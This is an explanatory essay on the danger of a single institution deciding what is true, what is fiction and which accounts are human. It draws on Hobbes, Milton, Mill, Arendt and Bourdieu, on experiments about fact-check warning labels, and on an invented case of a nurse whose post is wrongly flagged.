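# Who Decides What Is True, What Is Fiction and Who Is Human: The Risk of a Single Authority

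## What would it mean for one institution to define truth, fiction and who is human?

A classification authority is a body whose decisions about what is true, false, fictional, machine-made or human have practical effects on other people. Modern societies have many of them. Courts decide whether a newspaper has libelled someone, broadcasting regulators decide whether a programme misled its viewers, and social media companies decide which accounts to delete as bots. Each covers a limited area, and a person who disagrees with one can usually turn to somebody else.

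The risk arises when one institution, public or private, gains the final say over which claims are true, which works are fiction or machine-made, and which accounts belong to real people. Its say is final when nobody outside it can overturn its decisions. Such an institution could silence critics by ruling their claims false, present its own inventions as fact, or remove opponents from public discussion by declaring that they are not people. No known institution holds all three powers today, but governments and companies hold parts of them. Some of those parts are recent, because AI systems can now write, speak and appear on video well enough that people have begun to ask who or what is behind a message.

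### The three questions

A claim such as "The ward closed on Monday" is true if the ward closed on Monday and false if it didn't. Much of what people write is harder to classify, including predictions, moral judgements, jokes and claims for which the evidence is still coming in. An authority on truth therefore has to decide first which sentences count as factual claims, which is itself a considerable power. "The government has failed our hospital" could pass as an opinion or fall under a rule against false statements, depending on who reads it.

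Whether a work is fact or fiction depends on the work and how its author presents it. A novelist writes thousands of untrue sentences without lying because her readers know she is not asserting them. An official who mistakes satire for a factual claim can punish the satirist for falsehood, and one who classifies a true account as fiction gives readers a reason to ignore it.

AI has added the question of whether a person or a machine made a work. That question is separate from whether the work is true, though the two are easy to confuse. A person can write a lie, a program can produce an accurate weather report, and a novel is fiction whoever or whatever wrote it. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and civil society groups, describes a deception that a check on origin would miss. An operator runs many AI-powered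 accounts that repost what real people wrote, choosing only the posts that suit an agenda. The accounts give a false impression of popular support even though people wrote every word.

In this setting, the question is whether an account is human or machine. Adler and colleagues use "person" to mean a human being, and leave open whether a future AI system might deserve moral or legal standing. The question is narrower than that of identity, because a website may want to know that a real person holds an account without needing to know who. If a woman tells an AI assistant to answer her messages and post her advertisements, a machine runs the account on a human being's behalf. Whether that account counts as "human" depends on a rule that somebody has to choose.

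### From opinion to locked door

The same verdict can have very different consequences, depending on how much power the institution issuing it has. At its weakest, a verdict is an opinion that others may ignore. For example, a fact-checking group that rates a claim false can damage the author's reputation, but the claim stays published and readers decide for themselves whether to believe it.

A ruling backed by law changes people's position whether or not they agree with it. *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), the philosopher John Searle's classification of the things people do by speaking, explains how. Most factual statements are wrong if they do not match the world, but a declaration such as "you're fired" becomes true because the right person says it within the right institution. Judges and umpires make statements that are both factual claims and declarations. An umpire who calls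 a runner out is describing what happened on the field and may be mistaken, but once the call survives any appeal, the runner is out for the purposes of baseball "regardless of the facts in the case".

Searle saw nothing mysterious in an institution having the final say, because arguments have to end somewhere so that the next step can follow, such as a prisoner going to jail or going home. Finality is an ordinary and useful feature of institutions, not in itself a sign of abuse. But Searle also pointed out that a judge or an umpire can lie in a ruling, whereas someone who declares war cannot lie in declaring it. A classification authority can therefore know that its ruling is false, issue it anyway, and have it count. The remedies are a right of appeal and limits on the ruling's scope, like those that keep an umpire's call from having any effect beyond the baseball field.

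A single institution's rulings are strongest when they are built into infrastructure, as when software refuses to publish a photograph without the right label or a website will not open for visitors who cannot prove they are human. A person can break an ordinary legal ban, face the penalty and perhaps persuade a court that the rule was bad. When software enforces the rule, the forbidden act never happens, so there may be no breach to argue about. Authors also have to show in advance that nothing is wrong with a post, whereas before an official had to find something wrong with it.

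An opinion can gain much of this strength without any law. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an article by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of rapid AI progress, describes how this might happen with AI tools that judge what is true. People adopt tools they trust, and wide adoption earns a tool more trust, so an early, mediocre product could become very hard to displace, particularly if it recommends itself over its rivals. Forethought calls this trust lock-in. Users can still ignore such a tool, but one person's decision to do so changes little if newspapers, schools and search engines all rely on it.

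### Signatures, watermarks and credentials

A digital signature is a piece of data that a program computes from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not show whether the contents are true, because people can also sign false statements.

Provenance is a record of where a piece of content came from and how it changed, such as which camera took a picture and which program cropped it. Signatures make this record hard to forge. A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI system puts in its output so that a detector can recognise the output later. Adler and colleagues note that people can alter an output to evade detection, and that detectors make mistakes even on unaltered output. So a missing watermark does not prove that a human made something.

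A personhood credential lets an account holder prove digitally that they are a real person, and is designed not to reveal which person. An issuer checks people and gives out the credentials. A service provider, meaning a website or app, decides which credentials it accepts and what people may do without one. These powers are separate. An issuer can refuse someone a credential, and a service provider can refuse to recognise one that was properly granted.

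### One post, checked by several bodies and then by one

In an invented case, a nurse named Marta writes online that her hospital's emergency ward now shuts at night. She adds a photo of the locked door, brightened with an editing tool on her phone, and a short comic dialogue between two imaginary patients trying to fall ill during office hours. Everything in the post is honest, but every check reaches the wrong result. A fact-checker calls the hospital's press office, is given an old timetable, and rates the claim false. A detector finds traces of the editing tool and labels the photo machine-made. A reviewer mistakes the comic dialogue for fabricated quotations. When the website asks Marta to prove that she is human, the issuer of the credential she needs turns her down because her documents show different surnames from before and after her marriage.

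Suppose first that these checkers are independent of one another and have rivals. A local newspaper sends a reporter at eleven at night, who finds the door locked and says so in print. Marta can send the article to the fact-checker, and if it keeps its rating, readers can compare the two. She can publish the original photograph with its provenance record, or post it on a site that uses a better detector. A humour magazine may recognise the dialogue as humour. She can also apply to a second issuer. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers for a similar reason, since people could choose between proofs based on government documents, on bodily measurements or on the people who know them. Correcting the errors might still take Marta a fortnight, and some readers will only ever see the first rating.

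If a post disappears only when every checker rejects it, several independent checkers protect honest authors better than one does, but they also let more false posts through. Suppose there are three checkers whose mistakes are unconnected, and each wrongly rejects 5 honest posts in 100 and wrongly accepts 5 false posts in 100. An honest post then disappears about 1 time in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125), compared with 5 times in 100 with a single checker. A false post gets through about 14 times in 100 (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143), compared with 5 times in 100 with a single checker. Both results depend on the mistakes being unconnected, which they would not be if all three checkers phoned the same press office and got the same outdated timetable.

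If one office makes all these decisions and the same mistakes, the errors reinforce each other. The label marking the photograph as machine-made counts as evidence against the claim about the ward. The two bad ratings make Marta's account look like a bot, so the office asks her to prove she is human. She fails again because of her two surnames, and no other office can issue the proof. She cannot file a complaint either, because the form accepts submissions only from verified people.

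What she can do next depends on how much power the office has. If it only gives opinions, she can keep posting, with a string of bad ratings beside her name. If the law backs it, the office can order her to take the post down and fine her. She might then go to court, and if the court can reverse the decision, the office does not have the final say. If the office's rulings are built into the websites, the post never appears, and readers do not learn that anyone tried to publish it. People who live near the hospital can still read the notice on its door, but people in the next city cannot.

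The office might employ careful people who correct all this the next morning. It might even make fewer mistakes than the separate checkers do, since it has more money and better records. But Marta can now get a mistake corrected only if the office is willing to look again, and outsiders have no independent way to find out how often it should have done so.

### Orwell's ministry

The usual name for an institution like this is a "ministry of truth", a phrase from Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). In the novel, the Ministry of Truth is responsible for news, entertainment, education and the fine arts. The main character, Winston Smith, works there rewriting old newspaper articles so that the record of the past matches whatever the ruling Party now wants. Several employees may draft rival versions of the same speech. A senior official then picks one, and "the chosen lie would pass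 into the permanent records and become truth."

The ministry in the book also controls fiction and personhood, though this gets less attention. Its Fiction Department produces novels on machines, and another device composes sentimental songs for the masses without human help. In the cubicle next to Winston's, a woman spends her days deleting from the press the names of people the state has killed and therefore considers never to have existed. The Party calls such a person an "unperson". When Winston has to remove one of them, a disgraced official named Withers, from an old speech by Big Brother, he fills the gap with an invented war hero called Comrade Ogilvy. A few lines of print and a couple of faked photographs are enough to make people believe Ogilvy existed. Winston finds it curious that he can create dead men but not living ones. Modern forgers have gone further, as AI-powered accounts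 can pose as living people and reply to messages.

Orwell's Ministry of Truth is fictional, so it is not evidence that such an institution could exist. Unlike a modern regulator, it forges records as well as judging them, and it belongs to a state whose police watch Party members through screens in their homes. Critics today apply the name to many kinds of bodies, including some that only publish opinions, so a useful question in each case is what happens to a person who ignores the verdict.

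### The claims to test

The fear that one institution could gain lasting control over what counts as true, fictional or human depends on three claims. The first is that whoever makes these classifications can control what people do, and perhaps what they believe. This would be doubtful if people under such authorities had mostly gone on reading, saying and thinking what they liked. The second is that one institution could rule on claims, works and accounts alike, though rival interests, separate laws or incompatible technology might prevent this. The third is that such an institution could survive opposition from voters and rivals, as well as its own failures. Past monopolies that collapsed would count against this, unless something has changed since. The full danger requires all three claims to hold, but classification can seriously harm individuals even if these powers remain separate or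 temporary.

There is little direct research on this question. *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a long account by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, examines how AI might give a small group unchecked power. Alongside seizures of power and economic forces, it lists epistemic interference, the erosion of most people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests. It describes this as the least well-studied of the three dynamics, one that probably would not produce extreme concentration by itself but could contribute. Its tentative list of causes consists of secrecy, the speed of AI progress, biased AI advisers and campaigns of persuasion, and does not include an official body that rules on truth or on who is human.

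In *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post announcing her profile, Rose Hadshar (2025) wrote that she had found "surprisingly little analysis" of how epistemic interference could happen concretely, how much it matters or how anyone could stop it. She hoped that she had missed existing work, but thought it more likely that there was not much. She also had a hunch that the process might have an early point of no return, because people who can no longer make sense of events will probably lose every other contest too.

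More recent work includes Forethought's article on trust lock-in and *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research on AI systems that select the information people receive and often replace search engines. Both works are mainly about tools that people choose to consult, so they are closer to the fact-checker than to the office that can block Marta's post. The evidence on authorities that can compel people is mostly historical, and much of it concerns printing presses, propaganda ministries and population registers.

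## Should anyone have the final say on what is true?

An office with the final say on truth could be honest, well funded and more accurate than its critics. Its opponents therefore can't rely only on the risk of corruption, and its supporters have to explain why nobody outside should be able to overturn its rulings. Several of the arguments people still use come from seventeenth-century England, where king and Parliament fought a civil war and competed for control of the printing presses.

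### One judge to keep the peace

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), made the classic case for a single judge. In the ten years before the book came out, England had gone through a civil war, executed its king, and abolished the monarchy and the House of Lords. In a chapter called *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, Hobbes listed the powers that belong to a sovereign, meaning the person or assembly that everyone has agreed to obey. They include deciding which doctrines threaten peace, who may speak to crowds, and who examines books before publication. His reasoning runs like this:

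1. People create a sovereign to keep them at peace and defend them.
2. Anyone with a right to an end has a right to the means, so the sovereign may judge what peace requires.
3. People act on their opinions, so governing their actions well depends on governing their opinions well.
4. The sovereign must therefore judge opinions, or appoint the people who do.

Hobbes wanted a judge because unsettled disagreements can end in fighting. Any judge would stop that, so the sovereign need not be wiser than its subjects. He considered whether the sovereign might suppress a truth, and answered that a doctrine which disturbs the peace cannot be true, because peace is a law of nature. That answer might work for doctrines about how people should live, but it fails for facts. A report that soldiers fired on a crowd is true if they fired, even if it may start a riot.

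Hobbes had a stronger case when it came to courts. He argued that two farmers who disagree about a boundary need somebody to decide where it runs, or each will defend his land by force. He also gave the sovereign the right to award titles and fix each person's rank. His sovereign therefore rules on doctrines, disputed facts and people's standing, and he thought it dangerous to separate these powers from one another or from command of the army. He believed the English Civil War happened because most of the English had come to think that king, Lords and Commons shared the powers of government.

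Hobbes's argument is hardest to answer on the question of who judges the sovereign. If subjects accuse the sovereign of breaking its promises and the sovereign denies it, either nobody can settle the dispute and they return to fighting, or somebody can, and that somebody is the real sovereign. Hobbes pictured a chain of judges that must end somewhere, but constitutional governments arrange their judges more like a circle. Courts can strike down laws, legislators can start the process of amending the constitution that the courts apply, voters can replace the legislators, and courts settle election disputes. No single body settles every question. This arrangement works only while the bodies respect one another's decisions, and in Hobbes's England they had stopped doing so.

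Hobbes admitted that people under an unlimited ruler are exposed to that ruler's passions, but thought the worst of it hardly noticeable beside the miseries of civil war. John Locke mocked this kind of bargain in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), comparing it to people who protect themselves from foxes by letting lions eat them. Hobbes's comparison supports his argument only if a country must choose between one judge and chaos, and many countries with independent courts and a free press have gone generations without a civil war.

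### Agreed facts

In a modern version of the argument, the danger is paralysis rather than war. People need some shared facts to act together. A town can't usefully debate how high to build a flood wall if half its residents deny that the river has ever flooded. The philosopher Hannah Arendt (1967), in *Truth and Politics*, called freedom of opinion "a farce" without reliable factual information. Roger Berkowitz (2022), in *The Perils of Invention*, reads her as holding that losing truth damages politics more than losing justice does. The journalist Masha Gessen, in *Lies and the Law*, applies the idea to the United States, where roughly half the country defends factual truth and the other half attacks it, both treating it as opinion. Gessen concludes that the two halves "are not making a society together".

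The case for a single judge also assumes that an official ruling would produce the missing agreement, which is doubtful in the situations where people most want it. Someone who distrusts the newspapers, the universities and everyone who votes for the other party has little reason to trust an office whose head that party appointed. Both sides would try to control the office, and the losing side would treat the office's rulings as more propaganda. An authority can get people who already trust it to agree on facts, so it is least useful where trust has gone.

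A ruling can help people act together without changing anyone's mind. Voters who think officials miscounted an election may still accept that the certified winner takes office. The authority that certifies the result has to decide one question by a certain date, but it does not need power over what people say about the count afterward.

### Who would do the judging?

In *Areopagitica* (1644), the poet John Milton attacked the English licensing system, under which nobody could lawfully print a book without official approval. Supporters of the system said that bad books corrupt their readers. Milton replied that the licensers had to read these books too, so if the books corrupted readers, they would also corrupt the licensers. The system could work, he argued, only if the licensers were infallible and incorruptible, and nobody believed they were.

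Milton also doubted that the right people would take the job. Anyone with the learning and good sense to judge books well would hate reading enormous manuscripts in bad handwriting all day, so he expected the posts to go to people who were ignorant, careless or after money. A good licenser might be followed by a worse one, and even the good one would have orders to pass only what most people already accepted. Milton imagined a bookseller offering the state's approval as a guarantee and the reader answering, "The State shall be my governors, but not my critics". The reader's reason was that the state could be as wrong in choosing a licenser as the licenser was in judging an author.

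Milton argued that requiring a licenser's approval before printing would harm both authors and readers. Authors often improve a book while it is at the press, but the printer could not depart from the approved copy, so an author with a dozen late improvements would have to keep going back to the licenser or publish a worse book. A licenser could also strike a bold sentence from a dead author's work. In Italy, Milton had visited Galileo, by then an old man and a prisoner of the Inquisition, and had heard scholars complain that nobody there had written anything but flattery for years. He also worried about readers who believe something only because their pastor or an assembly told them to. He called them heretics "in the truth" because, even when the belief is true, they have no reasons of their own for it.

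Milton still accepted some limits. He excluded Catholicism from toleration, supported a rule that printers register their names, and was content for the authorities to burn harmful books after publication. He objected to requiring approval in advance. Samuel Johnson found this distinction unconvincing, and wrote in his life of Milton that leaving the press free because the courts can punish authors later is like sleeping with the doors unbolted because the law can hang a thief. By the time a court acts, the book has already been published, and the punishment draws attention to it.

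Johnson was right that punishment comes late, but licensing books differs from bolting a door. A householder who locks out a friend by mistake soon hears the friend knocking. A licenser who wrongly rejects a book hears from the author and hardly anyone else, because the people who might have defended the book never read it. If a court wrongly condemns a published book, some copies have usually reached readers, who can say that the court was wrong. Nobody can easily tell whether a system of licensing is working well, because its mistakes stay hidden.

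Milton's most famous argument is much weaker. He wrote that truth and falsehood should be left to "grapple", because nobody ever knew truth to lose in a free and open encounter. But in the same pamphlet he warned that a new truth can look less plausible than many errors, which is why a licenser is so likely to ban it. Readers make the same mistake, so they may well reject a truth the first time they meet it, and perhaps several times after that.

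### The judge's certainty

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), rejected the idea that truth always wins. He called it a pleasant falsehood that all experience refutes. By his count, the Reformation had broken out at least twenty times before Martin Luther, and each time the authorities put it down. His case against a final judge of opinions rests on how people come to know anything:

1. Everyone makes mistakes, including governments, majorities and whole ages.
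2. People correct their mistakes through experience and discussion.
3. They can therefore rely on a judgement only while others remain free to show that it is wrong.
4. An authority that forbids people to dispute its judgement destroys their reason for relying on it, and its own.

Mill raised the best objection to his own view. Governments collect taxes and fight wars on the basis of judgements that may be mistaken, so why can't they ban a dangerous claim when they are sure it is false? He answered that treating a claim as true because critics have had every chance to refute it and have failed is very different from treating it as true in order to stop them from trying. People could be so sure of Newton's physics, he wrote, only because anyone was free to question it. In the following century, physicists did question it, and Einstein's theory of relativity replaced it for great speeds or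 strong gravity.

The same reasoning applies to Hobbes's argument. A censor may claim to judge only whether an opinion is harmful, not whether it is true. But Mill pointed out that whether an opinion is harmful is itself a matter of opinion, and people can be just as wrong about it. Good character does not prevent such mistakes either. Mill regarded the emperor Marcus Aurelius as perhaps the best man ever to hold absolute power, yet Marcus Aurelius persecuted the Christians because he sincerely believed their religion would pull society apart.

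In Mill's view, even an authority that was always right would do harm. People who never hear a belief challenged forget the reasons for it and hold it as a "dead dogma" that they may abandon at the first plausible objection. After a few generations under such an authority, people would repeat true statements without understanding them.

Mill's argument fits religious and political doctrines better than it fits some kinds of lie. Suppose someone sends thousands of voters a message saying that polling stations will open on Thursday, when the election is on Tuesday. The message gives a false date, not an opinion to debate, and by the time anybody corrects it, the polls have closed. An official who blocks it assumes only that the date on the election notice is correct. Mill left room for this, since he would let the state punish a speech that stirs up a mob outside a corn dealer's house, but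 not the same words in a newspaper. His argument still supports a narrower rule. Officials may have to act quickly on a judgement that could be wrong, but they must keep an open record of what they blocked so that others can discover the mistake.

### Facts that nobody could work out again

Mill argued that persecution may stamp out a true opinion many times, but that over the centuries somebody will usually rediscover it. Arendt explained why this is not true of facts. If a tyrant burned every geometry book, people could work out the angles of a triangle again. But Soviet history books left out Leon Trotsky's part in the Russian Revolution, and nobody could rediscover his part by reasoning. Events could always have gone differently, so people know about them only through witnesses and records, and they lose that knowledge when the witnesses are dead and the records destroyed.

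This makes a final say over facts more dangerous than one over theories. Arendt told a story about Georges Clemenceau, France's leader at the end of the First World War. When asked whom future historians would blame for the war, he said he did not know, but he was certain they would not say that Belgium invaded Germany. Arendt was less certain. She wrote that erasing that fact would take a monopoly of power over the whole civilised world, but that such a monopoly was "far from being inconceivable", and that it was easy to imagine what would happen to facts if powerful interests had the last say about them.

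Arendt did not think a lying authority would end up with a population that believed it. Traditional political lies, such as a diplomat's denial of a secret treaty, were aimed at an enemy and concerned particular matters, and the liars knew the truth. Modern propaganda tries to replace the whole picture for people who remember the original, and the liars often come to believe it themselves. She compared them to a watchman in a medieval tale who raised a false alarm for fun, saw the townspeople run to the walls, and ran after them.

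Such a regime also has to keep changing its story. Arendt cited a Soviet memorandum of 1935 in which officials wondered what to do about old party speeches by leaders now in disgrace and books that Lenin had edited with them, and whether to confiscate a whole magazine issue because it contained an article by Trotsky. Each round of corrections shows the public that the authorities are lying without revealing the truth. People end up with what she called "a peculiar kind of cynicism", an unwillingness to believe anything, however good the evidence. *She Called Out Trump's Lies Decades Ago*, a Daily Beast article on her essay, also reports her more hopeful view that this degree of cynicism is difficult to produce.

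Arendt argued from history and examples and did not measure belief. If she was right, an institution with the final say could not expect to make people believe whatever it liked. It might not need to, because people who believe nothing will find it hard to agree on a complaint, let alone organise around one.

Arendt's view that facts are fragile could be used to argue that one powerful institution should guard them, but they are safer in several archives, some of them abroad. When witnesses disagree about an event, she wrote, there is no "third and higher instance" to appeal to, only other witnesses. A single judge of facts therefore has no better source than the witnesses do. It can do valuable work by listening to them carefully and storing what they say, but an archive that nobody else may copy or contradict is the easiest to falsify.

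### Official names

The arguments so far concern statements that are true or false whatever an authority says about them. Some official statements instead create the thing they describe, as when Searle's umpire calls a runner out. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu considered this one of the state's main powers. In *Social Space and Symbolic Power* (1989) and other works, he argued that people constantly compete over how to name and rank one another, and that the state has a monopoly on the names that count for everybody. When a court or licensing board calls a man a fraud, he can lose his profession, whereas the same word from a neighbour is only one person's view.

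Bourdieu argued that somebody has to draw the lines around social categories such as "skilled worker", "disabled" or "graduate", and that people who grow up with official categories start to use them, so a line that someone chose comes to look natural. He concluded that the state exercises power whenever it classifies people, even if it never threatens anyone. He called this symbolic violence, meaning domination that works because the people under it accept the categories as given. He also followed the chain of authority upwards, as Hobbes had. A sick note counts because a doctor signed it, the doctor has that authority because a university and a medical board granted it, and they have theirs because the state recognises them.

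The power of names is limited, however, and Bourdieu himself wrote that a way of dividing up the social world works better the more it is based on reality. A clerk who registers a living woman as dead can stop her pension, but her friends will still treat her as alive. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, and some astronomers went on calling it a planet. The union could change the textbooks but had no way to penalise anyone who disagreed.

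Bourdieu's point matters most for the question of who is human, which Mill's argument barely touches. An office that decides which accounts belong to people can leave every claim open to dispute and still exclude someone from every dispute by denying them the label "human", which everyone else takes for granted.

### Experts without rivals

Suppose the final judge were a panel of the best experts available rather than a sovereign or a censor. In *Expert Failure* (2018), the economist Roger Koppl defined an expert as anyone paid to give an opinion. He thought that how likely experts are to fail people depends less on how clever they are than on how society uses them, particularly whether they have rivals and whether they advise people or choose for them.

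| | Experts have rivals | Experts have a monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| **People choose for themselves** | Failure least likely | Failure more likely, because people hear only one opinion |
| **Experts choose for people** | Failure more likely, because people cannot refuse | Failure most likely |

Koppl assumed that experts respond to incentives and have blind spots like everyone else. A patient who can consult a second doctor may discover the first one's error and act on it. A patient with only one doctor may never hear of an alternative, and a patient whose doctor decides for her cannot choose an alternative even if she knows of one. When both are true, mistakes stay hidden and people cannot escape them. Much of Koppl's evidence comes from forensic science, where a single laboratory typically examines the evidence from a crime, often while working for the police. He proposed randomly sending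 some samples to a second laboratory, without telling either one what the other had found. His ranking of the four arrangements comes from economic reasoning and case studies, and nobody has measured how often experts fail under each.

Competition can corrupt experts too. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid agencies to rate the safety of their investments and could choose whichever agency gave the best rating. Several rival agencies were wrong at the same time. Koppl accepted that having many experts is not enough. Experts with the same training, professional body and source of funding may be no better at catching errors than one expert, like three fact-checkers who all phone the same press office.

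The American writer Jonathan Rauch argued in *Kindly Inquisitors* (1993) and *The Constitution of Knowledge* (2021) that science and other serious inquiry depend on two rules that deny anyone a monopoly on truth. The first is that no one gets the final say, so a claim counts as knowledge only if others could in principle refute it, and only for as long as it survives their attempts. The second is that no one has personal authority, so a check must give the same result whoever carries it out. People may still believe what they like. Someone convinced that the earth is flat can say so every day, but cannot demand that schools teach it, because the claim has not survived checking.

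Critics of Rauch's rules focus on the people who apply them. These people decide which papers a journal prints, which textbook a school buys and when a challenge has failed. If most of them share the same background and politics, they may overlook the same errors, and an outsider whose paper they keep rejecting will see little difference between them and a ministry. Rauch worried about this himself, and criticised universities for losing their diversity of opinion. Unlike under a ministry, though, the outsider can start another journal, which may be poor and have few readers but can be read without the old journal's permission.

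### Questions that courts and censuses close

Societies already let some institutions settle particular questions. Courts decide disputed facts every day and send people to prison based on their findings. A census fixes the population count used to allocate seats in parliament. Standards bodies define the kilogram. Few opponents of a single authority on truth would abolish any of these, so they need to explain why their objection to a ministry of truth does not also apply to courts.

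Mill's distinction largely answers this question, because an institution can settle a matter for a practical purpose and still leave people free to dispute the facts. A court decides what will happen to the defendant, but everyone else may go on arguing about whether he did it, and a newspaper can report that he is innocent the morning after the verdict. The 2020 US census determined how many seats each state would hold in the House of Representatives. In 2022 the Census Bureau published its own follow-up survey, which estimated that the count had missed, on balance, about 5% of Hispanic residents. The allocation of seats did not change, but people remained free to say the count was wrong.

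The kilogram is an easier case because its definition is a convention. Until 2019, a kilogram was the mass of a particular metal cylinder kept near Paris, and scientists now define it using a constant of physics. Nobody could show that either definition was false, only that one was more convenient. A standards body's ruling on how much weight a certain bridge can carry would be different, because the ruling could be false and the bridge might collapse.

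These bodies also have a limited remit. A judge rules on the case that the parties bring, and cannot decide unprompted that a novel is a work of journalism. Such limits make mistakes survivable, because a person who loses before one body keeps her standing with the others. An office responsible for deciding what is true would have no such limits, because it could involve itself in any subject.

Decisions can also be appealed, but every system of appeals comes to an end, as Hobbes would have pointed out. In 1953 Justice Robert Jackson wrote that he and his colleagues on the US Supreme Court were "infallible only because we are final". The court could still change its mind, and the following year it abandoned, for public schools, an 1896 doctrine that had allowed racial segregation. Lawyers had spent decades attacking that doctrine, as the law left them free to do.

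Appeal is of little use without that freedom. In 1975 an English court convicted six men of bombing two pubs in Birmingham, partly because a government scientist said his tests showed that some of them had handled explosives. The men tried to sue the police for beating them, but in 1980 Lord Denning, one of the country's most senior judges, stopped the case. He reasoned that if the men won, it would mean the police had lied and the convictions were wrong, which he called an "appalling vista". In 1985 a television programme showed that the scientist's test could also react to ordinary things such as the coating on playing cards, and the men had been playing cards on the train. The Court of Appeal reheard the case and upheld the convictions in 1988, then quashed them in 1991 after further evidence discredited the police records and the science.

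The men had spent sixteen years in prison, so the system did not work well. But the appeal judges could reconsider the case only because journalists, lawyers and rival scientists kept giving them reasons to, and no court had the power to rule that the television programme was false and take it off the air.

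## How does the power to classify become power over people?

A ruling affects people only when others act on it. If an office declares a post false, the harm to its author depends on whether readers believe the ruling, whether websites hide the post, whether her bank or employer treats her differently, and whether she can find out that others agree with her. Psychologists have run many experiments on how readers respond to labels. The evidence on the other factors is thinner and comes mostly from case histories and comparisons between countries.

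### Labels that change what people believe and share

Readers who see a warning label doubt the claim a little more and are less likely to share it, so fewer people see the post. A platform can also show labelled posts to fewer users, whatever those users think of the label.

*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 participants judged true and false news posts. Some participants, chosen at random, saw warning labels on most of the false posts. On average, the labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing of them by 24.7%. The effects were smaller, but still present, among people with little trust in fact-checkers. *Fact-checking works* (Maldita.es, 2024) reports reductions for this group of 12.9% in belief and 16.7% in intention to share, though this summary comes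 from a Spanish fact-checking organisation with an obvious interest in the result.

The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports two possible explanations from the researchers. People may accept a particular label while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general, or they may worry that sharing a post with a warning will hurt their reputation. If the second explanation is right, a label can stop a post from spreading without changing anyone's mind about it.

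A newer review, Sun and Xie's *Do Heuristic Cues Affect Misinformation Sharing?* (2026), found a weaker effect across 31 studies of the cues people rely on when deciding what to share. Fact-checks were associated with slightly less sharing (a correlation of −0.115), accounting for only about 1% of the variation. Anxiety was much more strongly associated with more sharing (0.343). Cues that a message came from an authority made no clear difference, so an official label may not influence people much by itself.

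Small reductions can still matter if they happen every time someone shares a post. Suppose 1,000 people see a story and each round of sharing reaches 1.2 times as many people as the one before. The tenth round reaches about 6,200 people. If a label cuts sharing by 24.7% in every round, each round is only about 0.9 times the size of the last, and the tenth reaches about 360 people. The story dies out even though about three-quarters of the readers who would have shared it still do.

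People on real platforms may behave differently from survey participants, who only say what they would share. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-made images, cites research on Twitter in which warning labels had no overall effect on how users interacted with posts, although well-explained warnings could reduce interaction. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has reported a much stronger effect. According to Maldita.es, at least 53% of European users who were about to share a post decided not to when they saw a fact-checker's warning. That figure includes any users who would have changed their minds anyway.

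The experiments that Martel and Rand combined put labels on false claims. A classification authority could also put them on true ones, by mistake or on purpose. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which wrong warnings lowered people's trust in accurate content, which researchers call the tainted truth effect. Once some posts have warnings, users also tend to trust unlabelled posts more, because they assume that somebody has checked them. The authority could therefore promote its own false claims by labelling other people's and leaving its own unlabelled.

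Readers do not seem to reliably protect themselves from politically biased fact-checkers by ignoring them. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025), warnings reduced false beliefs whatever the fact-checker's politics, and conservatives responded especially well to checkers from the other side. This helps readers if the checkers are honest, but it also suggests that a checker could keep much of its influence after a party took it over. However, the experiment tested warnings about real misinformation, not false warnings about true claims.

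### Denial of standing

An authority that decides who counts as a person, or as a legitimate organisation, can silence people without ruling on anything they say. It might happen like this:

1. An issuer refuses someone a credential or cancels the one she has.
2. Websites, banks and employers ask for the credential, because the law requires it or because checking people themselves would cost more.
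3. They all rely on the same refusal, so one decision stops her from posting, receiving her wages and opening an account.
4. The complaints office also asks for the credential, as it did in Marta's case.

The public has less to object to than when an office bans an opinion, because a refused credential looks like a problem with paperwork.

Governments already do something similar to organisations when they decide which civil society groups (charities, unions, campaign groups and other bodies outside the state) may exist. *State of the world 2021* (Boese and colleagues, 2022) found that this control had become more authoritarian in 37 countries between 2011 and 2021, and that repression of these groups had worsened in 44. The paper uses data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to score countries on hundreds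 of aspects of democracy.

Some governments exert power over organizations by giving them an official label. So-called foreign agent laws require groups that receive money or support from abroad to register as foreign agents. *Silencing Civil Society through Stigmatizing Narratives* (2024), a Power 3.0 podcast episode with the UN's expert on freedom of assembly, describes how hostile stories about such groups often prepare the way for these laws. In April 2021 Russia's justice ministry gave the label to Meduza, a Russian-language news site based in Latvia. Meduza had to put a notice about its status on what it published, and most of its advertisers left within weeks, even though the ministry had not declared any article false and people in Russia could still read the site. Meduza survived by asking readers for donations.

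An organisation can sometimes move abroad, as Meduza's founders had done, or close and start again under another name. An individual will find that harder, because systems that prove someone is human exist partly to stop people from coming back under a new name. The feature that keeps out a spammer also keeps out a person the issuer has wrongly refused.

### Criticism of the classifier

An office that rules on factual claims will eventually face a claim about itself, such as "the office got the hospital case wrong". Unless its rules exclude such claims, it can rule on this one too. If it calls a correct criticism false, fewer people see the criticism, and the office's record looks better than it is. People then trust the office more, and the next critic finds it harder to persuade anyone.

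Suppose an office makes 1,000 rulings a year and gets 80 of them wrong. Critics expose 50 of the mistakes, so the public sees an error rate of 5%. If the office rules that 40 of those 50 criticisms are false and hides them, the public sees an error rate of 1%, though the office is no more accurate than before. This can happen even if its staff are honest, because people who believe their original ruling was right will sincerely think a complaint about it is wrong.

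Russia went further and criminalised any reporting of news that the Kremlin had not approved, according to Article 19 (2022), a group that campaigns for free expression. Under such a rule, a journalist commits an offence by showing that an official statement is false. Article 19 argued that silencing critics helped make the invasion of Ukraine possible, which is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can observe how the same government would have acted with a free press.

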